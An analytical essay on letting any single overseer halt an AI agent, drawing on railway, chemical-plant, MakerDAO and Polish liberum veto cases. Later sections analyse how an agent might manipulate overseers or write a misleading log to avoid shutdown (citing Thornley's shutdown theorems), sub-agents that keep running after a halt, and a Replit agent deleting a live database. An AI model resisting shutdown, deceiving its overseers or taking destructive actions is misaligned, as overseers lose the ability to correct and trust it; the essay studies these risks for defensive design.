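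A stopped train endangers the trains behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail. When the next train set them off, its driver had to stop.

Stopping a train can also endanger the people on board. On current British trains, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes only when the train is at a platform. Between stations, where the train may be in a tunnel, the alarm alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

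A stationary train full of frightened people is not safe until someone explains what is happening and lets them out. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in August 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, a train stopped with two of its six carriages in the tunnel, and about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers evacuated themselves. Perez concludes that the alarm worked as designed in both cases, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it, and the doors stayed shut.

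A halted system can also be safe at first and become dangerous later. On the night of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

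A defender of the first premise can reply that these cases count only against particular ways of stopping. An operator can shut down a plant in sequence, a driver can continue to a platform, and a crew can set enough hand brakes. This is a good reply for plants and trains, because engineers have spent generations working out their safe states. It is weaker for AI agents. The EU AI Act does not define the "safe state" in which it requires high-risk systems to halt, and Perez found no other instrument that does.

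### An agent halted halfway

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to convert the doses in 200,000 medication records from tablets to milligrams, in batches, while the wards keep using the records. An overseer shuts the agent off after 120,000. A doctor who sees a dose of "2" can no longer tell whether it means two tablets or two milligrams. Stopping the agent midway has made the database more dangerous than it was before the conversion or would have been after it.

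Database transactions partly solve this problem. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the whole conversion is one transaction, an abrupt stop is safe because the database discards the unfinished changes. But long conversions often run as many separate transactions, and a stop between two of them still leaves some records converted and others not. A transaction also cannot recall a message that the agent has already sent to a supplier. A controlled stop would finish the current batch, restore the old format or mark each record with its unit, and only then pause the agent.

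Halting an agent that runs a live service can be dangerous. If an agent sends patients' monitor alarms to the nurse on duty, nobody receives those alarms once it stops. Critch and Krueger point out that simply ceasing to control a situation can be extremely unsafe, as when an AI system is driving a car or flying an aircraft. They treat shutdown as one kind of handoff, in which control passes safely to people or another AI system. One definition they suggest for a safe shutdown is "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely." For the alarm agent, that would mean that before it stops, a particular nurse has the list of open alarms and the monitors send new ones directly to her.

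Critch and Krueger warn that a handoff method that works for one system may not work for another. A method for returning a car to its driver might fail for air traffic control, where several people have to coordinate as they take over. A hospital that has rehearsed handing alarms to one nurse on one ward has not shown that it can do so on every ward at once.

### Sub-agents that keep running

An agent can often start sub-agents and give them parts of its task. Suppose the purchasing agent has started three, which negotiate with suppliers, schedule vans and update stock records. The pharmacist orders a halt, and the controller ends the purchasing agent's program. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, that sub-agents may then keep running without anyone seeing or governing them. The pharmacist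 would believe she had stopped the purchases while one of the three kept making them.

Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal passes it to every agent it has started, and those agents do the same. In an emergency, the quickest way to stop the main agent is a category 0 stop, but this is also the most likely to leave its sub-agents running, because it kills the program that would have passed the signal on. A separate controller that keeps its own list of sub-agents would avoid this, as long as no agent can start another without registering it.

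Reid and colleagues also recommend giving agents a limited lifespan, so that any agents a shutdown misses will stop on their own, and capping how many can run at once and how much they can do. Suppose each of the three sub-agents expires after ten minutes and can place at most two orders a minute. If the stop signal never reaches them, they can place no more than 60 orders in total. A shorter lifespan lowers that number but makes a sub-agent more likely to expire in the middle of useful work. Expiry should therefore also trigger a controlled stop, or the hospitals will have half-converted records even though no one ordered a halt.

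Perez describes similar proposals for hardware, in which processors stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorization. The 1898 railway rules also treated the absence of a signal as a reason to stop. If a driver ran over a detonator and saw no further signal, he had to act as though he had seen a danger signal.

None of this applies to an agent that belongs to someone else. If the purchasing agent has delegated work to a supplier's agent, the hospitals can ask the supplier to stop it but cannot stop it themselves. Reid and colleagues note that once an action has crossed into another organization, reversing it requires human or legal procedures, which are far slower than the agents.

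### What a delay costs

The second premise is best supported by cases like the sedative purchases, where a short delay is a nuisance and a missed halt could kill someone. The break-even ratio worked out earlier uses a single figure for the harm of a false halt, but that harm can rise suddenly as the halt goes on. If the wards hold 36 hours of stock, a two-hour pause does almost no harm, but a two-day pause leaves patients without medicine. Halting the alarm agent may cause serious harm in less than a minute.

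Some delays are dangerous from the start. Critch and Krueger give the example of an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid. If it defers to one person's decision to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. Perez imagines an agent that diverts power from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. An overseer would be right to halt it, but the plants would take days to recover, and the population would have no other supply in the meantime. Even a justified halt may repair none of the damage, so a plan for halting the agent needs to include how to restore the water.

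A halt can also harm people far from the system. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, criticizing the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second, similar order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself probably accounts for some of that decline. Still, the effects lasted longer than the suspension, so counting only the hours a system is offline can understate the harm of halting it.

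Few lawmakers have taken into account the harm that shutting down an AI system could cause. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that weighs the harm of stopping.

But an overseer can often stop the dangerous activity without stopping everything. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing." This prevented new flights without the danger of interrupting those under way. The purchasing agent could likewise stop buying sedatives immediately but complete the deliveries already on the road. The second premise is therefore true of many more systems, though it may still be false of the city grid.

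### What a pause cannot undo

The third premise is strongest when an overseer can only pause the system, because a paused agent can resume, while some harms, such as a patient's death, are irreversible. A lost database can also be hard to recover. Reid and colleagues mention an AI coding agent from Replit that deleted a live production database. Pausing such an agent a minute before the deletion would have delayed its work by a minute, but a later pause would not have restored the data.

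Pausing an agent can cause harm because events around it continue. Suppose the agent places a duplicate order at 10:00 and is due to check for duplicates at 10:20. The supplier allows cancellations until 10:30, but the pharmacist pauses the agent at 10:15. When it resumes that afternoon, its state is unchanged, but the hospitals now have to pay for the order. If a patient missed a dose during the pause, resuming the agent does not undo that either.

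A halt can also destroy the evidence needed to settle the dispute that led to it. Perez notes that cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need, without undoing anything the agent has already done elsewhere. If the logs were corrupted, neither the four colleagues who thought the purchases were sensible nor the pharmacist who disagreed could show who was right.

A narrower version of the premise is still useful. Overseers can usually reverse a pause more easily than they can reverse the worst harms, provided that someone attends to deadlines during the pause and the logs survive. The premise gives little support to letting one overseer terminate a system.

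### What the dissenter knows

Groups can easily agree on a comforting explanation. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensation problem. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. One person who doubted the usual explanation might have changed the outcome.

The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules show how an organization can use scattered knowledge. Engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog signalmen all had to carry detonators on duty, and any of them could put a danger signal on the line. The railway gave that power to the people likely to be near an obstruction, since they would probably see it first.

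But the overseers who want to continue may also know something the dissenter doesn't. The pharmacist's colleagues may have heard about a coming shortage, and a plant operator may know that an abrupt stop would release gas. The fourth premise applies to both sides, so it favors the dissenter only in combination with the first three. If a pause is safe, reversible and causes little disruption, everyone can compare what they know during it. They may not get that chance if a lethal delivery goes out first. As the earlier calculations showed, the pharmacist's order also deserves more weight if her colleagues haven't checked for themselves or can't see what she sees.

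### Systems that nobody can afford to stop

Critch and Krueger also see the danger of sudden shutdowns as a general argument against creating AI systems that would cause widespread harm if they stopped without warning. On this view, if nobody can safely halt an AI system that runs a city's power grid, the mistake was making the city depend on it.

An organization may come to depend on an AI system without anyone deciding to. A hospital might begin with an agent that suggests orders for staff to check. The suggestions are good, so after a year the staff approve them without looking. The hospital then leaves two purchasing jobs vacant, and the people who knew which supplier to call in an emergency retire. Each step saves money and looks reasonable, but by the end the hospital cannot function for a day without the agent. Reid and colleagues warn that people who oversee large volumes of automated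 work may gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need to oversee it. Critch and Krueger compare AI systems that lack handoff procedures to companies that become "too big to fail", which governments cannot replace when they begin to malfunction.

This objection is serious if the argument is treated as a rule about what to build, because the system was harmless to stop when people approved it. It does not defeat the argument if people apply the argument throughout a system's life. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for humans, which keeps their skills in use. Critch and Krueger suggest that large numbers of people could train and drill for taking over from AI systems. The hospital could run its purchasing without the agent for one day a month. If the wards ran short, the hospital would learn that a halt was no longer safe while it could still switch the agent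 back on.

Such drills cost money and will sometimes cause small harms, and an organization under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to skip them. Some systems may also be worth depending on, as modern cities depend on electricity. The argument is most persuasive for surprise shutdowns. A city may depend on an AI-run grid and still be able to stop the AI if human operators can take over within minutes.

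### A planned stop that any overseer can start

The four premises all hold under fairly specific conditions. The halt has to stop everything the agent has started and preserve the agent's state and logs. The people and systems that depend on the agent have to manage without it for at least as long as an investigation takes. The dissenter must have noticed something her colleagues have not already checked and explained. The purchasing agent could meet these conditions on most nights, so a simple pause would be a reasonable default for it. The alarm agent and the half-finished conversion do not meet them.

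For systems like these, an overseer's order should start a planned sequence that ends in a safe state. For the agent converting medication records, the plan might be:

1. Block the start of any new batch and the launch of new sub-agents.
2. Finish or reverse the batch in progress.
3. Mark every record with its unit, and tell the wards that both units are in use.
4. Pause the agent and its sub-agents, saving their state and logs.
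5. Check at each site that nothing is still running.

The hospitals would have to work this out before they deploy the agent. Perez argues for an interruption plan that binds every party that must cooperate for a stop to work. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard covers part of such a plan by asking developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long it would be before each took effect everywhere.

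A controlled stop gives a dangerous agent more time to do damage. Suppose the danger is real with probability p, the agent would then do h units of harm per minute, and the controlled stop takes T minutes. If an abrupt stop would itself do A units of harm, cutting the power is better when

p × h × T > A

If p is 23% (the earlier figure for a single alarm that nobody else has checked), h is 2 and T is 10, the expected harm from waiting is 4.6 units. Cutting the power is then right if it would do 1 unit of harm, but not if it would do 20. Blocking the most dangerous actions reduces h, so that step should come first. The plan can also set a deadline, after which the controller cuts off the agent's access even if some steps remain.

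As with any halt order, the controller, not the agent, has to carry out the sequence. Planning the sequence in advance also makes it easier to let any one overseer act. By law, only qualified operators may perform an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant, partly because the steps require skill. If experts have already built the steps into the controller, the pharmacist only has to recognize a danger and give the order. Her colleagues can argue for a restart once the system has reached its safe state, but none of them should be able to interrupt the sequence partway, since that could leave the system in the same dangerous condition as an abrupt stop.

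## Blocking by hostile, coerced or mistaken overseers

A controller that obeys the pharmacist without waiting for a second opinion will also obey an overseer who is mistaken or bribed, or someone impersonating an overseer. Suppose that at two in the morning the controller receives a pause order for the purchasing agent, validly signed with the finance officer's key. His four colleagues check the agent and find nothing wrong with it.

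### Five halts that look alike

The finance officer may have made an honest mistake, such as reading a month's total as a single order. He may be a standing objector, who sincerely believes that no hospital should let software buy drugs and will order another halt as soon as this one ends. He may be a saboteur who wants the deliveries to fail, or an extortionist who has told the board that the agent will keep stopping until it approves his budget. Or someone may have stolen his key or be threatening him.

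The signature is valid in all five cases, so his colleagues can't tell which one they face by checking it. They need to know, because a response that works in one case can do harm in another.

| Case | What makes it less likely or less harmful | Effect of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Better information and training | Makes honest overseers slower to act |
| Standing objector | Another place to argue about whether to use the system at all | Penalizes a sincere opinion |
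| Saboteur | Careful selection, and backups that limit the damage | Deters only someone who expects to be caught and minds |
| Extortionist | Backups that make a halt easy to endure | Deters if the expected penalty exceeds what he can win |
| Stolen key or duress | Secure keys that someone can replace quickly | Falls on the victim, who may then hide the theft |

The standing objector is hard to deal with because he is doing what the rule allows. If he orders a halt whenever the agent runs, his opinion becomes the hospitals' policy, although the other four overseers disagree. This could lead to the outcome Critch and Krueger fear, in which stakeholders shut a system down so often that it is not worth sharing. They suggest that research on explaining AI systems and on settling disagreements might help. They also imagine a service that detects when a conflict of interest or personal bias may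 be distorting an overseer's view of a risk, and encourages him to reconsider or stand aside. They acknowledge that a service that pushes too hard for agreement could produce groupthink. That pressure might lead the pharmacist to drop the objection that the single-overseer rule exists to protect.

An extortionist may never need to order a halt. If a halt would cost the hospitals C, and the board thinks he will carry out his threat with probability q, the board does better to give in to any demand that costs less than q × C. Threatening a short pause gives him no leverage if the wards are well stocked, but threatening to stop the agent that relays patients' alarms would give him far more. Critch and Krueger warn about malicious access in the extreme case, where an AI system is so deeply integrated with society that the threat of a shutdown is itself a source of power. A log of halts would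 not record successful threats, so the hospitals can't use it to judge how much extortion is going on.

### The most that a voting rule can withstand

Suppose that some overseers act wrongly, for whatever reason, and the others order a halt exactly when they should. The tolerances given earlier for industrial sensors then apply to overseers too. A k-of-n rule withstands k − 1 wrongful halt orders, and it withstands n − k wrongful refusals because k overseers are still left to order the halt. Together, the two tolerances are

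(k − 1) + (n − k) = n − 1

| Rule, with five overseers | Wrongful halt orders withstood | Wrongful refusals withstood |
|---|---|---|
| One-of-five | 0 | 4 |
| Two-of-five | 1 | 3 |
| Three-of-five | 2 | 2 |
| Four-of-five | 3 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 4 | 0 |

Raising k by one lets the hospitals withstand one more wrongful order but one fewer wrongful refusal. Giving some overseers more weight than others can't raise the total number of wrongful orders and refusals that a rule withstands. Suppose the smallest group that can halt the system has m members. The rule then withstands at most m − 1 wrongful orders. If it also withstands b refusals, any n − b overseers must be able to halt the system, so n − b is at least m. The total, m − 1 + b, is therefore at most n − 1.

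When any one overseer can halt an AI system, adding overseers protects against more refusals to order a needed halt, but not against wrongful halts. For a hospital to withstand one hostile overseer, whether he orders a wrongful halt or refuses to order a needed one, it needs at least three overseers and a rule that two must order a halt.

Suppose each overseer independently has a 1% chance of being compromised during a year. If any one of n overseers can halt the agent, the chance that an attacker gains that power is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% for five overseers and 39.5% for fifty. To prevent a justified halt, the attacker would need to control all five, which has a probability of one in ten billion. If a halt required all five to agree, the attacker would instead have a one in ten billion chance of being able to halt the agent and a 4.9% chance of being able to prevent a halt. If it required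 two of the five, the chance that attackers could halt the agent would be about 0.1%, and they would need to control four overseers to prevent a halt. These figures would be much worse if one person could reset several overseers' credentials, as the hospital's head of IT could in the earlier example.

A saboteur can also time a halt for a night when the wards are down to two hours of stock, whereas an overseer who misreads a log will usually do so on an ordinary night. When the hospitals compare the harm from a false halt with the harm from a missed one, they should therefore consider the harm on their worst night as well as the average.

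### MakerDAO's shutdown module

MakerDAO is one of the few organizations that have given a minority the power to stop an automated system and then argued in public about how that power might be abused. It runs a blockchain lending protocol that issues Dai, a currency meant to stay close to one US dollar. Holders of a token called MKR voted on how to run the protocol, and its Emergency Shutdown Module let a minority of them close it entirely and return its assets to users. According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, documentation published under the protocol's later name, the module was meant to counter a hostile majority or a critical bug, such as one that would let a thief take the assets backing Dai.

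Holders voted for a shutdown by depositing MKR in the module, which destroyed the tokens. The shutdown could begin once the deposits reached a threshold. An early plan, described in MakerDAO's *How New Blockchain Apps Make It Easier To Use DeFi* (2021), set the threshold at 50,000 MKR. It would also have created a single-overseer rule by letting voters appoint monitors, called Emergency Oracles, that could each shut down the protocol alone.

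MakerDAO later made shutdown harder. Its 2022 proposal *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* raised the threshold from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR, more than 15% of the supply. One fear was that someone who had bet on a fall in MKR's price would force a shutdown to collect on the bet. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a 2022 research note by forum member AstronautThis, estimated the attacker's profit. At $1,500 a token, the destroyed MKR would cost the attacker $225 million and the bet would earn at most about $157 million, a net loss of about $68 million. By the same figures, the MKR destroyed under the old threshold would have cost $150 million, leaving a profit of about $7 million. Most of the assumptions favor the attacker, but the estimate leaves out bets on other currencies that might fall at the same time.

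AstronautThis raised two other problems that a high price did not solve. An attacker backed by a state might not care what a shutdown cost. And honest holders who learned of a critical bug would probably do better to sell their MKR than to destroy it, so the price deterred the people the module was meant for as well as profiteers. The community had also not agreed on when a shutdown would be legitimate, and the note suggested that it consider disabling the module. *Forum at a Glance* (nothsa, alec and artem_gordon, 2022) summarized the informal poll that followed. Without the module, MKR holders could still shut the protocol down by an ordinary vote, but only after a 48-hour delay.

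The module lasted almost three more years. In May 2025, Sky (2025) put a package of changes to a vote that disabled the module by setting its threshold to infinity. The package was part of replacing MKR with a new token, SKY, and included no separate reason for retiring the module. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit*, a review of the new code, left the economic effects of disabling the module out of scope. Elem and Talmon see the retirement as a sign that such last-resort powers are hard to maintain, because people might trigger them maliciously and because closing a whole protocol takes enormous coordination. Their explanation fits the 2022 debate, but the module counted deposits of MKR, which the protocol was about to stop using for votes, so it would have needed replacing anyway.

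None of these sources reports that anyone abused the module. Elem and Talmon add that no major protocol has carried out a full shutdown by vote in a crisis, so we also can't tell from MakerDAO's experience whether an honest minority would have paid to use the module. The 2025 package did add a tool that lets the protocol's voters cancel decisions they have approved but not yet carried out. This helps a majority that changes its mind, but it doesn't replace a minority's power to stop a hostile majority.

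### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, provides a longer record that includes real abuse. Under the liberum veto, any single deputy could end a session and cancel every law it had already passed. The practice is usually dated to 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit and the others accepted that one refusal was enough to end it.

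Over the next century, powerful nobles broke up sessions through deputies who depended on them, and foreign governments bribed deputies to do the same. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. We would expect such bribery from the earlier arithmetic. In a chamber of 150 members, a 1% chance of compromise for each gives a 78% chance that at least one is compromised, and an outsider who can choose whom to approach will do better than chance. Russia found the veto so useful that in 1768 it made itself the guarantor of the Commonwealth's constitution, including the veto. The Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what was left of the country.

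Historians disagree about how much of this the veto caused. Many have long argued that it paralyzed the state and left it unable to defend itself. Others see it mainly as a symptom, arguing that great nobles with private armies and neighboring states with larger ones would have crippled the Sejm under any voting rule, and that local assemblies kept raising taxes and troops when the Sejm failed. Some add that the veto had protected regions and religious minorities from being outvoted. The last two partitions also came after the veto was abolished.

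The Commonwealth's workaround is evidence that the veto mattered. Nobles could form a confederation, a sworn league whose parliaments decided by majority, and these parliaments passed major laws in the same country, with the same nobles and neighbors. The comparison is imperfect, since nobles formed confederations when many of them already wanted something done, but it is hard to believe the veto was harmless.

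A deputy's veto was also more destructive than a pause because it erased finished work, as if the finance officer's order had recalled every delivery since the start of the month. The Polish case is therefore a stronger warning against letting one overseer terminate a system than against letting one pause it.

### Reducing what one overseer can do

The simplest protection is to have fewer overseers. Going from five to three lowers the chance that at least one is compromised from 4.9% to 3.0%, but in the earlier example it also raises the share of dangers missed from 1.0% to 6.4%. Critch and Krueger would give such access, if it exists at all, only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions. For the hospitals, that might mean keeping the vendor and the regulator and dropping the pharmacist, the person most likely to recognize a dangerous drug order. Whoever shortens the list will also be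 tempted to remove the overseer who objects most often first.

Hospitals could instead limit what each overseer can stop. Curve, a blockchain exchange, has an emergency committee that can stop the issue of new reward tokens or pause a particular reserve. It cannot freeze customers' deposits and withdrawals, so even a corrupt committee could not hold customers' money hostage. Similarly, the finance officer might be able to stop only orders above a certain value. But he then could not stop dangers outside his limits, such as the agent placing hundreds of small orders for a lethal drug.

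Another exchange, Balancer, set its power to pause some of its pools of customers' money to expire after a fixed period, so that customers would not have to trust anyone with that power forever. When a thief attacked in November 2025, according to Elem and Talmon, Balancer's team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there. Its power to pause the older pools had expired, so the limit meant to prevent abuse also kept the team from stopping the theft there.

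Requiring overseers to explain their halts would be less burdensome. The controller would carry out the halt at once, and the overseer would have an hour to log what she saw and what she feared. She should not have to give the reason first, because an emergency may leave no time to write one and some sound suspicions are hard to put into words. Over several months, the log would reveal a standing objector, whose reasons never refer to anything the agent has just done, but not a saboteur who can describe a plausible danger.

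Counting halts does not expose a saboteur either. In the earlier model, each overseer raises a false alarm on 2% of safe days, so an honest overseer orders about seven false halts a year. If the hospitals treated more than three a year as suspicious, they would suspect over 90% of honest overseers. To wrongly suspect fewer than one in a hundred, they would have to set the threshold at fifteen, and a saboteur could then order fourteen without arousing suspicion.

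A cap on repeated halts has a similar problem. An honest overseer in the model would order about nine halts a year, including those for real dangers. If each overseer could order only three a year, the pharmacist would reach her limit in about four months, on average, and could order no more that year. The hospitals could soften the cap by requiring a second overseer's signature from the fourth halt on. That would replace the single-overseer rule with a two-order rule for the rest of the year, which may be acceptable if it happens rarely.

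Limiting repeated reasons works better against the standing objector. Once the hospitals have investigated his claim that software should not buy drugs and decided to continue, that claim alone could not justify another halt, though he could still act on something new. However, someone has to decide what counts as new, and the first investigation may have been wrong. The controller can't make that judgment in the middle of the night, so it should still carry out his order, and the hospitals should have a quick way to dismiss a halt that repeats a rejected reason.

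*A new defence against governance attacks* proposed a milder alternative to MakerDAO's module that combined several of these limits. A minority of MKR holders could have blocked the majority's pending decisions for a limited time, a week in the proposal's examples, without shutting down the protocol. After one use, the block would have been unavailable until an ordinary vote restored it. This prevents endless stalling, but a false alarm would use up the protection, and a hostile majority would have no reason to restore it. The proposal also acknowledges that a malicious minority might block an urgent repair.

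### Suspending an overseer during a halt

Critch and Krueger propose that access to shutdown controls should probably be revocable when someone suspects abuse or a security breach. They do not say who should be able to revoke it, and the single-overseer rule can depend entirely on who holds that power.

Suppose any three of the hospitals' five overseers can suspend another, and that a suspended overseer's orders lapse. The pharmacist halts the agent because of the sedatives. Three of her colleagues disagree, vote to suspend her, and the agent resumes buying. Her halt would have lasted only if no three overseers had wanted to end it, which means that at least three of the five, including her, had refused to vote for suspension. In general, if m overseers can suspend another, a halt lasts only if at least

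n − m + 1

overseers refuse to suspend. With n = 5 and m = 3, that number is three, so the veto has become a majority rule. If suspension needs all four of her colleagues, the number is two, and she needs one ally.

The two rules still differ while some overseers are absent. An ordinary majority rule counts a sleeping colleague in favor of running the agent because he hasn't ordered a halt, while this rule counts him in favor of the halt because he hasn't voted to suspend. The pharmacist's order might therefore hold until the others wake up. Once all five have voted, the two rules give the same result.

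MakerDAO's module had this weakness. It was meant to protect against a hostile majority of voters, but any majority could disarm it. Sky warned that even an honest majority probably would if it saw deposits building up, since it might want to keep trolls from closing the protocol. A minority that moved too slowly would lose its tokens and stop nothing, so the documentation advised its members to organize first, preferably in secret.

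The hospitals could give the minority that speed by delaying suspensions. A suspension would never cancel a halt already in force, and it would block future halts only after seven days' notice. The pharmacist's halt would then stay in force even if her colleagues voted to suspend her. But a majority planning something risky could suspend her in advance and wait a week. A saboteur given notice of his suspension would also have seven days to order more halts.

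A week is much too long when someone has stolen a key. In October 2024, a thief used compromised wallets belonging to developers of Radiant Capital, another lending protocol, to steal about $50 million. Elem and Talmon recount that Radiant's council had paused the protocol on every affected network within about two hours after the theft began, and that the protocol removed the compromised signers four and a half hours later. The hospitals would want to cancel a stolen key even faster. But if three overseers could declare a colleague's key stolen, they could use that power to silence her.

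Replacing the key without removing the overseer avoids this. The pharmacist could cancel her own key at any time, and a deputy she had chosen in advance could cancel it if she was missing or acting under threat. The deputy would then hold a new key until she returned. The hospitals would still have five independent overseers, and the majority would have gained nothing. The arrangement fails if the deputy is corrupt or if the same person is threatening both of them, so the deputy should work somewhere else.

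When abuse is suspected, the hospitals could leave the decision to an outside reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser. The five overseers could not appoint or dismiss the reviewer by themselves. Three colleagues could ask for a suspension, but only the reviewer could grant it.

| Who can suspend | Can colleagues defeat an honest lone halt? | What a hostile overseer can still do |
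|---|---|---|
| Any three colleagues, at once | Yes | Stop the agent until three colleagues vote |
| All four colleagues, at once | Yes, if she has no ally | Keep it stopped if he has one ally |
| Any three colleagues, after seven days | Not a current halt, but later ones | Order further halts for a week |
| Outside reviewer | Only by persuading the reviewer | Keep it stopped until the reviewer decides |

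None of the four options in the table stops a hostile overseer quickly while fully protecting an honest one, because nobody can reliably tell them apart at the time of the halt. The reviewer is the most promising option because the decision rests with someone who has no stake in keeping the agent running. But the decision then depends on one person, who may be slow, wrong or corrupt, and who may see only the vendor's log.

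The reviewer should decide only whether the overseer abused his power. An extortionist could happen to halt the agent on the same night it starts buying sedatives, and proving his bad faith would not show that the agent is safe. Suspending an overseer should therefore leave the agent paused until somebody has checked it, and any other overseer should be able to adopt the halt as her own.

### Penalties and honest overseers

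A penalty deters an abuser only if he expects to lose more than he gains. If the finance officer could gain $100,000 by abusing his power, and investigators would correctly identify half of all bad-faith halts, the penalty has to exceed $200,000. If the investigators also mistake one honest false alarm in twenty for abuse, each false alarm costs an honest overseer $10,000 on average. An overseer who raises seven false alarms a year would expect to lose about $70,000 annually. Few people would accept such a post, and those who did would learn not to halt the system when they were unsure.

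A larger penalty raises both amounts in the same proportion, so the deterrent depends on how much more likely investigators are to punish an abuser than an honest overseer. In this example, they are ten times as likely. MakerDAO's module had a ratio of one, because it destroyed the tokens of everyone who used it. The remaining holders could later vote to compensate people who had acted honestly, but Sky warned that this was not guaranteed.

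*A new defence against governance attacks* proposed improving the ratio by locking up depositors' tokens, for a month in its examples, instead of destroying them. The majority could release them early. The paper describes a false alarm and a deliberate attempt at stalling that are identical until the last step, when the other holders return the tokens if they conclude that the depositors acted in good faith and leave them locked if not. An honest minority might risk so mild a penalty, but the people judging its motives are the ones whose plans it has just blocked, so they may mistake disagreement for bad faith.

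Even a modest penalty can make overseers wait for one another. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, the chance that none of five overseers acts is 5.6% when an overseer who orders a halt loses a tenth of what she gains from it. If fear of punishment doubles that loss, the chance rises to 13.4%. Similarly, Critch and Krueger write that people who share control of an AI system may keep their disagreements to themselves unless they are reassured that they will not be unfairly punished for revealing unusual preferences or biases.

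The hospitals could penalize only things an honest overseer has no reason to do, such as attaching a demand to a halt, inventing a log entry or lending someone a key. An overseer who was merely wrong, even seven times a year, would face questions about her training but no punishment. This rule would catch many extortionists, because they have to tell somebody what they want. It would miss a saboteur who gives a believable reason and asks for nothing, so the hospitals would have to guard against him with spare stock and staff who can place orders by hand.

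## How the rule changes the AI's own incentives

The AI itself may also try to exploit the single-overseer rule. If it can tell that its overseers decide whether it keeps running, it may have a reason to influence them. The number of orders needed for a halt determines how many overseers it has to influence.

### Persuading one overseer or all of them

Under the single-overseer rule, an AI can get itself stopped by persuading one overseer to order a halt, but to keep running it must keep all n from ordering one. A unanimity rule, which requires all n to order the halt, reverses this because any one overseer can prevent it by refusing. This asymmetry is an inference from how the rules count orders, not a published theorem.

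Suppose the hospitals' five overseers are all about to halt the purchasing agent, and the agent has an 80% chance of talking each of them out of it. Now suppose instead that none of them plans a halt, but the agent wants one and has a 20% chance of persuading each overseer to order it. The table gives the agent's chances of success in each case if the overseers respond independently.

| Rule | Overseers it must keep from ordering a halt | Chance of avoiding a halt | Overseers it must persuade to order one | Chance of getting halted |
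|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-five | 5 | 33% | 1 | 67% |
| Two-of-five | 4 | 74% | 2 | 26% |
| Three-of-five | 3 | 94% | 3 | 6% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 99.97% | 5 | 0.03% |

Under the single-overseer rule, talking four of the five out of a halt gains the agent nothing. Under majority rule, three are enough.

The agent's 33% chance of avoiding a halt assumes that the five overseers judge independently. If they all rely on a log that the agent writes, one misleading entry could persuade them all, and the chance would rise to 80%. The agent avoids a halt as long as no overseer calls one, so an overseer who never notices a danger helps it as much as one who accepts its explanation. An agent that has an incentive to be halted can raise the chance of a halt above 67% by approaching the overseer who is easiest to alarm.

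### Why an AI might try either

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about when an agent will try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Here, saying that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something means only that it acts as if it does.

At some moment the agent can leave the button alone or try to make a press more or less likely. The first theorem shows that it will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome where it keeps running, and try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome where it stops. The theorem requires only modest conditions, including that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, favors a better chance of whatever it prefers, and does not mind manipulating the button as such.

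An agent with no preference about being stopped would have no reason to do either, but the second theorem implies that useful agents will rarely be indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. It prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, so it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, which means there are at most six ties and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

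The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 in the next period. But if a shutdown would prevent that discovery, the agent will also give up the 50 facts to avoid the shutdown. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices.

Designers could train an agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough, because nobody can yet check that the dislike covers every kind of manipulation or is strong enough to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Designers could also drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. In a separate post, also titled *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

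### Five buttons instead of one

Thornley assumes, for simplicity, that all humans want the same things. The theorems can still apply when overseers disagree, because they depend only on how the agent's actions change the overall chance of a shutdown. The single-overseer rule is like having five buttons, any of which stops the agent. If each overseer has a 2% chance of pressing their button, as in the earlier example, dissuading one overseer lowers the chance of a halt only from 9.6% to 7.8%. If all five had to agree, dissuading one would lower the chance to zero.

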